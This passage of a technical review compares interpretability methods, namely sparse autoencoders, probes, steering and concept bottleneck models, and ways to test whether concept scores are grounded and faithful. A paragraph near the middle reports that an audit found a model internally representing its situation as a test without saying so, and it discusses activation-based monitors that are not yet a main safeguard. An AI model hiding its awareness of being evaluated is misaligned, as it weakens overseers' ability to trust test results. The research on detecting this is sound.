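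Difference in means, the simplest method with labels, subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples. In the earlier two-activation example, the photos with red wings average (5, 4) and the others average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 2), which points in the same direction as the linear probe's vector.

The benchmark tests detection and steering. Steering means changing a model's activations as it generates text, usually by adding a concept's direction, so that the concept appears in the answer. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a 0 on any of the three gives a score of 0.

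| Method | Labelled texts per concept | Detection AUC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 144 | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 144 | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both purposes | 144 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE unit chosen with the labels | 144 | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 144 | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE unit chosen by its description | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |

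In detection, most of the SAEs' deficit came from choosing the wrong unit. Using the labelled texts to pick a better one raised their score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to the best method's 0.942. The rule about equal label budgets matters because most of the initial gap came from only one method having labels, and the gap was just 0.025 when both had them.

Even a score of 0.917 is weak evidence that a unit represents its concept well, because counting words gave almost the same score. Texts written to include a concept tend to contain words that indicate that concept.

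The methods ranked differently on steering. The linear probe used the same labels as difference in means and detected concepts equally well, but it steered worse than an SAE unit. A direction that separates two sets of texts does not necessarily make the model write about the concept. Using labels to choose SAE units slightly lowered their steering score. Labels were most useful to ReFT-r1, which trains its direction partly on the steering task. On average, prompting still steered better than every method that edited activations.

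Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the unit descriptions, which often name a word when the unit responds to something more abstract. For the smaller Gemma model, they also had to use SAEs trained on a version without instruction tuning, which breaks the rule of using the same backbone. This mismatch is unlikely to be the main cause, because the gap in detection was wider on the larger model.

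### 113 probing tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on multiple SAE units with probes trained on the original features of Gemma 2 9B. The 113 yes-or-no tasks included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they trained the SAE probe on the 16 or 128 units whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples.

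The researchers expected SAEs to be most useful when labels are few or unreliable. If an SAE's units already correspond to concepts, a probe has to find only a few relevant ones and has less opportunity to fit noise.

They also had to avoid favouring SAEs, since the best of many could win by luck. Where possible, they simulated a practitioner who picks the best method for each task on validation data and then applies it to test data. They compared the practitioner's test results with and without SAE probes among the options. For wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs, where validation data would mislead the practitioner, they compared one SAE probe with one ordinary linear probe.

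| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | The practitioner chose SAE probes for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly |
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples | No average gain from SAEs |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of labels flipped | No average gain |
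| Unfamiliar inputs | Eight tasks with changed test texts, such as translations | SAE probes often did worse |

A unit can fail on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a unit for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not mention this limit.

In one case, training without labels was an advantage. An SAE unit that responded to ungrammatical sentences disagreed with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On mislabelled sentences, the unit beat both an SAE probe with 128 units and an ordinary probe, which had learned from the wrong labels. But an ordinary probe could also flag the suspicious sentences, so finding them did not require an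 SAE.

Kantamneni and colleagues also showed that SAE probes can look better when they use more tokens than the probes they are compared with. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage for SAE probes that took each unit's maximum over a whole text. The later study found that such probes outperformed an ordinary probe that used only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. That share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information from all tokens.

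### Better dictionaries and better-chosen units

SAE designs have improved since those dictionaries were built, so the results could be out of date. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant.

Lower reconstruction error may not help preserve a particular concept. Two dictionaries can have the same total error even if one blurs red wings and preserves curved beaks while the other does the reverse. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) therefore adds a training term to preserve the information that linear probes can read. On GPT-2, this reduced the discrepancy between the original probes' predictions and those of probes refitted to the reconstructed features by about 11%, with no loss of reconstruction quality. On Pythia-160M,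 another small model, it did not improve probes limited to five units, whose AUC was 0.004 lower on average. That test covered only one pair of dictionaries, but it suggests that a dictionary can preserve a concept without concentrating it in a few units.

For steering, better selection of SAE units looks more promising. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds directly to Wu and colleagues and reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It also notes that researchers had made no dedicated effort to label SAE units with supervision. If such labels improve steering, the result supports combining dictionaries with labels rather than doing without labels. In a preliminary note in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report that a unit's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

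Detection results from other kinds of model mostly agree with the 2025 tests. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studied a network that predicts protein shapes. For helices, a common local shape, a labelled probe reached an F1 of 0.85 and the best single SAE unit reached 0.73. For strands, another local shape, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. A probe that read all the SAE units recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1 in the first part of the network and about 82% in the part that generates the structure. The SAE had therefore kept most of the information but spread it over several units.

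*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders* (2026) found the same pattern in a physics model. A probe predicted, with an AUC of 0.925, whether the model would reconstruct a particle's direction badly, but no single SAE unit passed the researchers' checks for that property. As the paper acknowledges, the probe had an advantage because it could combine all 256 features. For image models, *SwordBench* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that SAE directions are often no cleaner than those of linear probes.

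### Known and unknown concepts

All these tests begin with a list of concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains the poor results. When a user already knows the concept and can supply it as an input, there are many ways to detect it or steer with it. SAEs are more useful, they argue, when the concept is the answer the researcher is looking for. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, even if it is an everyday idea such as surprise.

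They attribute the detection results to a reconstruction losing some of the information in the original features, which a probe on those features can still use. That loss matters less to someone who wants a list of candidate concepts, which a probe cannot provide.

Movva and colleagues studied which properties of news headlines predict how many readers click on them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the headlines' features, selected the units that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe those units. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word sequences or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

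Their other main example comes from Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 study of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A sparse dictionary showed that units for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had started the second. Changing the activations confirmed that the model planned its rhyme in advance. A researcher using a fixed list of concepts would have had to guess beforehand that "rabbit" was relevant.

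Similarly, the SAEs in the protein study did worse than probes on known shapes, but a companion study found that the same SAEs had units for functional patterns that a standard protein database doesn't list.

Discovery can also work with less reliable units. Once a unit has suggested that a concept matters, a researcher can label new data for that concept and test the hypothesis without the unit. A unit that misses half of all relevant headlines can still suggest a correct hypothesis, though the same fault would be serious in a detector. The approach therefore still requires concept labels, but only at a later stage. Choosing units that predict clicks also requires click counts, which are a kind of task label.

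The distinction fits the evidence well, but it partly reflects which tests researchers have run. The known-concept results come from hundreds of concepts with measured baselines, while many discovery results are case studies. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may still become competitive on known concepts, and cite recent positive results. They note that someone who cares mainly about controlling models could accept their distinction and still see little reason to work on SAEs.

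### The differences side by side

| | With concept labels | Without concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts appear | Those on the list, if the input contains evidence for them | Whatever helps to reconstruct the data or perform the task, with prominent properties often first |
| Units per concept | One number or vector by design | Often several, and one unit can also combine several concepts |
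| Purity | Highest in standard bottlenecks in the 2023 tests, but concept whitening did no better than methods without labels | Varies widely between methods |
| Stability | The list fixes the names, but a different labelled dataset can change a concept's direction | Two runs may activate only about half of the same units |
| Coverage of the task | Limited by the list, unless the scores leak other information | Usually broad, though single units can miss much of a concept |
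| Label cost | From 144 machine-labelled texts per concept to millions of human judgements for a whole dataset | None for training, but matching and checking units requires labels or human effort |

The evidence is strongest for the number of units per concept, since studies of language, proteins and particle physics all found concepts that a probe could detect but no single unit captured well. It is weaker for purity, because the broadest comparison used small artificial datasets and older methods. Stability is hard to compare directly. A bottleneck model assigns "red wing" to the same unit in every run, but that unit may rely on different evidence in the photo from one run to the next.

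Learning concepts from labels generated by a vision-language model falls between learning with and without annotations. The two approaches can also be used in sequence. For example, a user can find an unexpected concept with an SAE, collect labels for it, and then train a probe to detect it reliably.

### Where practice stands

After the negative results of the 2025 tests, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, the team described a broader shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress directly.

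*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a method that needs neither concept labels nor a fixed dictionary. The method trains two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

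The method removes the step of naming units, but it has a familiar weakness of training by reconstruction. It rewards any description from which the second copy can recover the activation, and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. They also report that the descriptions became more informative during training.

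Other work reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers with a single linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a preliminary result in *Circuits Updates* that a version averaging over less noisy data reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had shifted from fully decomposing networks into interpretable parts to safety work that could prove useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so overseers increasingly need to read the models' activations. The team has found it difficult to fully explain a network's mechanisms but has made more progress in translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on such tools, although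 the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

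## Testing whether a concept score rests on the evidence it names

A bottleneck model gives a photo of a scarlet macaw a "curved beak" score of 0.95. The answer is correct, but the model may have identified the species from its red feathers and inferred the beak from the species. Neither concept accuracy nor leakage scores can reveal this shortcut. If the score is 0.95 for every bird with a curved beak and 0.05 for every other bird, it contains exactly the information in the true label, whichever part of the photo the model used.

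*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as a minimal set of input features that fully determines the concept. For "curved beak", these are the pixels that show the beak. A concept score that rests on this region should stay the same when only pixels outside it change.

When a model infers the beak score from the species, and the label predictor has learned to use that score as evidence of the species, a birder who inspects the beak and corrects the score will not get the intended effect. The inference may still seem sensible, since a birder who sees a macaw from behind also infers its beak from its species.

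### Four tests of one score

The energy pointing game starts from an attribution map, which assigns each part of the image a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Grad-CAM, a common way to make such maps, combines the feature maps of a late layer according to how strongly the score responds to each. The test, which comes from *Score-CAM* (2019), divides the positive attribution inside the marked region by the positive attribution in the whole image. Suppose the map for "curved beak" has 16 cells, and the two in bold cover the beak:

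| | Left | Centre left | Centre right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper middle | **6** | **1** | 2 | 0 |
| Lower middle | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The positive values add up to 20, and 7 of that lies on the beak, so the score is 35%. An older version of the test checks only whether the highest value falls inside the region. This map would pass that version, although 65% of its positive attribution lies outside the beak. The size of the region also matters, since a map spread evenly over the image would score 12.5% when the beak covers two of the 16 cells.

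When a dataset marks parts only as points, a researcher can measure how far the map's peak lies from the right point. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the peak and checked whether it contained the annotated part. On CUB, the box contained the part only 12% to 26% of the time for standard bottlenecks, depending on the backbone, and 10% to 28% of the time for hard bottlenecks.

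Huang and colleagues suspect that the cause is average pooling, which mixes features from across the image before the model predicts any concept. Their own design compares learned part patterns with each location separately, and it passed 42% to 71% of the time. The comparison with older models somewhat favours this design, because its maps come from the model's own calculation, while theirs depend on an attribution method.

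A peak on the beak still doesn't prove that the score depends on the beak. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) points out that the features at one location in a deep network can encode information from elsewhere in the image. Occlusion tests the dependence directly by blurring the beak and measuring how far the score falls. Blurring any region can disturb a network, so the test also needs a control. The paper uses other marked parts of the same image that don't overlap the part being tested and are closest to it in area.

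Suppose blurring the beak lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.40, while blurring an equally large piece of wing lowers it to 0.90. The drops are 0.55 and 0.05, and the difference of 0.50 is evidence that the score depends on the beak. In a real case without a control, Huang and colleagues show that removing a bird's head lowered the predicted probability of a grey forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

The fourth test replaces one attribute of a bird and keeps the rest. Image generators tend to fail at this and may produce an ordinary blue jay when the prompt specifies one with a yellow crown. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) therefore generate two images together, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. Both start from the same random noise, which the generator removes step by step. Where its predictions for the two images are similar, the method averages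 them. It gradually reduces this averaging so that the images can diverge, and discards the second image at the end.

For each combination of bird and attribute, the researchers generated 500 images and kept the 50 with the highest confidence scores for the new attribute from a vision-language model. People then checked samples and rejected unreliable combinations. This left 38,400 images covering 33 species and 32 attributes.

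A model receives two scores on these images. S⁺ is the share of images in which it detects the new attribute, and S⁻ is the share in which it does not detect the old one. Neither is meaningful alone, since a model that always predicts "absent" gets an S⁺ of 0% and an S⁻ of 100%. One bottleneck in the test scored 0.4% and 100%.

People scored 94% and 97%. A jointly trained bottleneck with 97% concept accuracy on ordinary CUB photos scored 34% and 54%. Training it on labels for individual photos lowered the first score to 27% and raised the second to 67%, so better labels did not solve the problem.

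Vision-language models also did poorly at choosing one attribute from a group, such as the possible crown colours. The best model was correct 47% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing and 92% for people. The models chose the bird's original attribute in 18% to 27% of images. Bottlenecks that take their concept labels from such models could therefore inherit the same reliance on species.

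### The CUB audit of trained models

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues applied several of these tests to models trained on CUB. They first checked how much of each model's accuracy its visible concept scores could support. After training, they held the scores fixed and fitted a linear classifier to identify the species from the scores alone.

With species-level labels, a concept embedding model identified 76.9% of the birds, while a classifier given only its concept scores identified 69.7%. With labels for individual photos, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. In both cases, a linear classifier given the full concept vectors came within two points of the model's accuracy, so the information missing from the scores was in the vectors. For a standard bottleneck, the gap was 3.6 points with species-level labels and 1.0 with photo labels. Part of that gap may come from fitting the classifier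 after the model was trained instead of training them together.

The concept scores can also contain species information that doesn't come from the named parts. To test this, the researchers restricted how much of the photo each feature could depend on. An ordinary ResNet50 backbone can combine evidence from across the image, whereas a BagNet backbone computes each feature from one small square patch, and each concept score comes from the patch that best matches the concept. All the models in the next table learned only from species-level concept labels, without a task loss.

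| Backbone | Patch size, in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No small-patch limit | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 16% |

The fall from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from combining evidence across the photo. The 43% is close to the 37.5% the researchers obtained from the workers' labels alone. A patch of 9 by 9 pixels may also be too small to show real evidence, such as a wing pattern. Changing the backbone may alter more than the patch size, so Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the 29-point difference as an exact measure.

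Even with BagNet-33's small patches, adding a task loss that trains the model on species labels raised bird species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Small patches make it possible to trace a concept score to its source without an attribution method. In images 224 pixels wide, the researchers checked whether the centre of the patch behind each score was within about 34 pixels of the right body part. They included only concepts that were present and detected by the model, and whose body part was visible.

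| Part that the concept names | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on photo labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

The model trained on species-level labels used the head to predict labels for the body, wings and tail, because the head is distinctive enough to predict them without seeing those parts. Training on photo labels reduced this reliance on the head. A stricter test measured whether the patch was closer to the right part than to another part with the same description, for example closer to a white belly than to a white throat. The model trained on species-level labels passed 51.9% of the time and the model trained on photo labels passed 56.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Limiting the patch size controls how much evidence a score can use, but the labels influence which patch it uses.

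The occlusion test compared the BagNet-33 model with the concept embedding model, both trained on species-level labels. Blurring the named part lowered the BagNet scores, which range from −1 to 1, by 0.437. This was 0.355 more than blurring a random region did. Blurring the named part lowered the concept embedding scores, which range from 0 to 1, by only 0.034. This was 0.017 more than blurring a random region did and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part did.

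The same blurring changed the concept embedding model's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, but a user looking at the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change. The BagNet scores changed more, but often when the wrong part was blurred. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for those parts' concepts by only 0.135.

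The concept embedding model's small drop may be partly due to converting logits to probabilities, which compresses changes near 1. If the logit falls from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. Reporting the change in logits as well would show whether the evidence weakened without visibly changing the probability. However, other results are consistent with the audit's. Saralajew and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jeon and colleagues in which label-free bottlenecks kept 87% to 90% of a concept's score after the researchers deleted its region.

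### CBM-Bench on three datasets

The audit covers one dataset and a few models. In November 2026, Alshami and colleagues published a broader comparison of six supervised bottlenecks on CUB, PartImageNet and a single-object subset of Pascal-Part. Concept accuracy was at least 95% in 16 of the 18 model-dataset combinations, the exceptions being the minimal bottleneck on CUB and on Pascal-Part.

The next table gives the range of energy pointing game scores across the six models. It includes two other attribution methods. Guided Grad-CAM adds pixel-level detail to Grad-CAM's coarse map, and input × gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the concept score's sensitivity to that pixel.

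| Attribution method | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26% to 40% | 11% to 17% | 6% to 7% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 53% to 68% | 20% to 23% | 8% to 10% |
| Input × gradient | 22% to 29% | 11% to 12% | 5% to 6% |

Some of the scores are low because the parts are small. Averaging the part sizes that Alshami and colleagues list gives about 7% of the image for PartImageNet and 5% for Pascal-Part. A map spread evenly over the image would score about the same, so the models did up to three times as well as an even map on PartImageNet but often barely better on Pascal-Part. The higher CUB scores are harder to interpret because the sizes listed for CUB are those of whole birds. These scores probably show that the models looked at the bird, which is much easier than finding the beak.

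The choice of attribution method also changes which model scores best. On CUB, the minimal bottleneck had the lowest score with Grad-CAM but tied for the highest with input × gradient. The rank correlation between those two methods was −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part, so the ranking from one is a poor guide to the ranking from the other. Localisation was weak on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part with all three attribution methods.

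The substitution test does not use attribution maps. On the SUB images, the six models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that rarely predicts that any attribute is present could also score below 50%, so a comparison with the removed attribute is more informative. The models predicted the removed attribute in 39% to 50% of images, and every model predicted it more often than the new one.

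Giving the concept loss more weight generally raised S⁺ but lowered S⁻. The models apparently became more likely to answer "present" in both cases, which isn't the same as better grounding.

### Measures for concepts without labels

A unit that a model learns without concept labels has no marked region and often no name. Alshami and colleagues tested five such models with measures that don't need these labels either.

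Semantic coherence measures whether a concept highlights similar things in different photos. DINOv2, a general image model, computes features at each location in a photo, and these are averaged with the attribution map as weights. This gives one vector per photo for the highlighted region, and coherence is the average cosine similarity between these vectors. On MS COCO, a collection of everyday photos, the five models' average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.35.

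A concept score can have high coherence without being grounded in the evidence it names. If a "curved beak" score always highlights the macaw's red wing, the highlighted regions are very similar, but none of them shows the beak. Photos of a single class also look alike, which raises the coherence of any concept specific to that class. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) correct for this in a related measure by subtracting the consistency of a random concept with random attribution maps. They developed the measure because part annotations missed some of the patterns their model used, such as a ship's mast or the blaze on a dog's face.

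A concept can also combine several meanings. The visual polysemanticity score (VPS) takes the 15 photos that activate a concept most, computes the same region vectors and sorts them into two to six groups. It then checks how separate the groups are, using the silhouette score. For one vector this is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other vectors in its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, s is 0.75, which indicates clearly separate groups. If the average for the best grouping reaches a chosen threshold, the concept counts as mixed. The model's VPS is the share of its concepts that are mixed.

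An earlier measure, concept polysemantic entropy (CPE), uses text descriptions of the highlighted regions instead. It cuts out the regions, has a vision-language model describe each in a short phrase, merges phrases with the same meaning, and calculates how evenly the regions are spread across the resulting descriptions. If all 15 regions get the same description, the entropy is 0. If they are split evenly between three descriptions, the entropy is 1, its maximum.

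CFM and MSAE ranked among the most mixed models by CPE but as the least mixed by VPS on the three main datasets. Both models use Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested groups of units at several levels of detail.

Alshami and colleagues attribute the disagreement to CPE's use of words and cut-outs. A single phrase such as "wing" can cover both a bird's wing and an aeroplane's, which hides a mixture. A vision-language model might also label the same beak "hooked bill" in one photo and "parrot face" in another, which suggests a mixture where there is none. Cutting out the region requires a threshold, and a poorly chosen one can remove the context needed to recognise the part.

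Alshami and colleagues also asked 45 people to judge 60 concepts. These judgments had a rank correlation of 0.51 with VPS and 0.18 with CPE. This favours VPS, but the weaker correlation has the smaller p-value, so the two correlations must come from different amounts of data. The researchers don't claim that the difference between the correlations is statistically significant.

VPS can wrongly count a concept as unmixed when it highlights many unrelated things, say 15, because the vectors then form no clear groups. This may explain why a model called D-CBM had the second-lowest VPS on MS COCO, 38%, but a coherence of only 0.19. Reading VPS alongside coherence guards against this mistake. VPS also depends on the threshold, and all five models look largely unmixed when it is strict.

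Dictionary disentanglement, the third label-free measure, applies only to sparse autoencoders and checks for redundant units. A unit's score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between its direction and each of the others, with negative similarities counted as zero. In the earlier macaw dictionary, the combined direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has similarities of 0.6 with red feathers, 0.8 with the curved beak and 0 with foliage. These average 0.47, so the unit scores 0.53.

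The three models based on sparse autoencoders all scored high, but averaging over a large dictionary makes high scores easy to get. In a dictionary of 8,192 units whose directions are otherwise unrelated, having an exact copy lowers a unit's score by only about 0.0001. Reporting each unit's highest similarity would reveal such copies. Alshami and colleagues acknowledge that well-separated directions can also be meaningless.

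### Unnatural images and concepts without a region

A blurred beak on a sharp bird is unlike anything in the training photos, so the blur itself, rather than the loss of the beak, may lower the score. Controls help only if blurring the control region disturbs the network as much as blurring the beak does. Raman and colleagues also propose a test that uses only real photos. It records the largest difference in score between photos with the same concept label. A single misclassified photo can produce a large difference, so a high result may reflect an ordinary error rather than poor grounding.

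A network may still fail on generated images partly because the whole image is unfamiliar, since no model has trained on blue jays with yellow crowns. People's score of 94% shows only that the new attributes are visible. Bader and colleagues also kept only species that a classifier recognised in every generated test image. Species cues may therefore be stronger in SUB than in ordinary photos, which would make networks more likely to rely on the shortcut.

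The choice of test depends mainly on what the dataset marks:

| What is available | Suitable tests |
|---|---|
| Outlines of the relevant parts | Occlusion with controls of similar size, then the energy pointing game with several attribution methods |
| Points on the relevant parts | Distance from the peak to the point, and occlusion of a patch around it |
| Named concepts but no marked regions | Attribute substitution, with people checking the images |
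| Discovered concepts without names | Semantic coherence together with VPS |

When outlines are available, occlusion is the first test to use because it changes the evidence and measures the effect on the concept score, whereas an attribution map only estimates where the evidence was.

Some concepts have no single region to mark, such as a bird's overall size, which depends on the whole bird and often on the objects around it. Raman and colleagues note that when the local region is the entire image, nothing lies outside it, so every model passes a locality test. Saralajew and colleagues left size, overall shape and primary colour out of their localisation test for this reason. Substitution still works for such concepts. In dSprites, a researcher can change only the size of a shape and check that the size score changes while the scores for shape and position stay the same.

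## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model's computation

A model may identify a bird without using its "red wing" score, even if the score is accurate, free of leakage and based on the right pixels. It is easy to confuse the claim that someone can read a concept from the model's features with the claim that the model uses the concept to reach its output.

Suppose a layer has two activations, where a₁ is high when a photo shows a red wing and a₂ is high when it shows a curved beak. If the later layers compute the "macaw" score as 3a₂, a probe on this layer can detect red wings perfectly, but changing a₁ never affects the score. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the probe that the model uses red wings to compute the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in the field, describes this kind of error as a mismatch between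 what researchers measure and what they claim.

### How much of the accuracy the concepts can reproduce

The completeness score, which Yeh and colleagues proposed with their 2020 discovery method, compares the accuracy achievable from the concepts alone with the accuracy of the full model. It first subtracts what guessing would achieve from both:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (model accuracy − chance)

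Suppose a model correctly identifies the species of 73% of birds, choosing from 200 species, and a classifier that receives only the concept scores correctly identifies 43%. Guessing is right 0.5% of the time, so completeness is (43 − 0.5) / (73 − 0.5), or about 0.59. Completeness is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 1 when it matches the model's accuracy.

A completeness of 0.59 does not mean that the concepts explain 59% of the model's decisions. The model is right on 73% of the photos and the concept classifier on 43%, so both could be right on as few as 16% (73 + 43 − 100). Comparing their answers on each photo, including the photos the model gets wrong, measures more directly whether the concepts reproduce the model's decisions.

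Even perfect agreement would not prove that the model uses the concepts, because the new classifier may combine them in a way that the model does not. A long list of irrelevant concepts can also reach a completeness of 1, as in the "pizza" and "violin" example, so researchers should also calculate the score for the same number of random directions.

### A small step along the concept direction

The method of Kim and colleagues, known as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), provides some evidence of use because it examines how the class score responds to the concept. For each image x of a class, it computes

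S(x) = ∇g(a) · v

Here a stands for the layer's activations, g is the function that turns them into the class score, and v is the concept activation vector. S is positive if a tiny step along v raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

In the earlier example with activations for red feathers and foliage, the "red wing" vector was (0.89, 0.45). The next table gives made-up gradients for four macaw photos.

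| Photo | Gradient of the macaw score | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.89 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.22 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 1) | 0.27 |
| 4 | (−2, 0) | −1.78 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75, although the average of S is −0.10. The method counts signs because, as *Best of both worlds* (2021) explains, the derivatives have no known scale. A high score therefore means that the concept raises the class score for most images, but the effect may be small.

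A high score can also arise by chance. If the later layers only add up the activations with fixed weights, the gradient is the same for every image, so any direction, even a random one, scores exactly 0 or 1. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the usual check. Researchers train about 30 vectors for the concept, using the same concept images but different random images each time. They then train other vectors to separate one set of random images from another, and compare the two groups' average scores with a t-test.

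The scores for random vectors usually average close to 0.5, because swapping the two random sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.8, for example, into 0.2. Kim and colleagues could therefore test against 0.5 directly.

Even a small effect can pass the test. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2 between them, an average of 0.52 differs significantly from 0.5. If a researcher tests 112 irrelevant concepts at the 5% level, about five or six will pass by chance.

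### Removing a concept, or several in turn

Removing a concept completely is a stronger test than a tiny step. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, define removal as the smallest change to the features h that brings the concept's activation to zero. For a concept that a direction v represents, this gives

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

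They define addition as a very small step, h + εv, much as TCAV does. After either change, they measure the difference in the model's loss, its score for one class, or all its output probabilities.

If the unscaled "red wing" vector v is (2, 1) and a red-winged bird has features h = (6, 2), then v·h is 14 and v·v is 5, so removing the concept gives h − (14/5)v = (0.4, −0.8). The second activation is negative, which is impossible in the many networks that set negative values to zero. The later layers then receive features that no photo could produce, and this alone may change their output.

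A more realistic edit lowers v·h only to 4, its value for the two photos without red wings in the earlier example. This gives (2, 0), the features of one of those photos. Real layers have hundreds of dimensions, and the edited features will never match a photo's this closely, but the edit still replaces the concept's value with one that occurs when the concept is absent.

If removing a concept doesn't change the model's output, the model may still use that concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same output. When a researcher removes one, another can compensate.

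Insertion and deletion curves extend removal to a whole set of concepts. Alshami and colleagues rank a bottleneck's concepts by how much, on average, masking each one changes the correct class's score. A deletion curve records performance as they mask the concepts in that order. For an insertion curve, they mask all the concepts, then restore them in the same order. The table shows made-up deletion results for a model with four concepts.

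| Concepts masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most important first | 80% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy, random order | 80% | 65% | 45% | 25% | 10% |

The area under the curve is about 29% for the ranked order and 45% for the random one. This gap is evidence that the top-ranked concepts matter to the output.

Alshami and colleagues call this property output completeness, but it differs from the completeness score. Output completeness measures whether a few concepts carry most of the evidence, so a model that relies equally on 100 concepts does badly. Masking a leaky concept score also removes whatever else the score encodes, so the fall in accuracy may not be due to the named concept.

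### Correcting the concepts in a bottleneck

For a bottleneck model, researchers often plot accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. This test is more demanding than removing concepts because the output has to become correct, not just change. If accuracy rises, the label predictor responds to the concept values and has learned roughly the right link between concepts and labels.

A rising accuracy curve doesn't show how the model reached its original answer. Skirzyński and colleagues tested an energy-based bottleneck whose accuracy could rise with every correction, even though its uncorrected predictions don't use its concept scores.

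The labels can also make the curve rise too easily. With species-level labels, correcting all 112 CUB concepts practically gives the model the answer, which is why species accuracy in Park and colleagues' experiments rose to almost 100%. This shows only that the label predictor can recognise a species from its full description, not that the model recognises birds by their parts.

A useful control is to replace the predicted concept values with those of a different species. If the output changes to that species, the label predictor follows the concepts even when they contradict the photo. If the output stays the same, the model is using other evidence. A drop in accuracy as more predicted concepts are replaced with their true values usually indicates leakage.

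### Which measures are reliable

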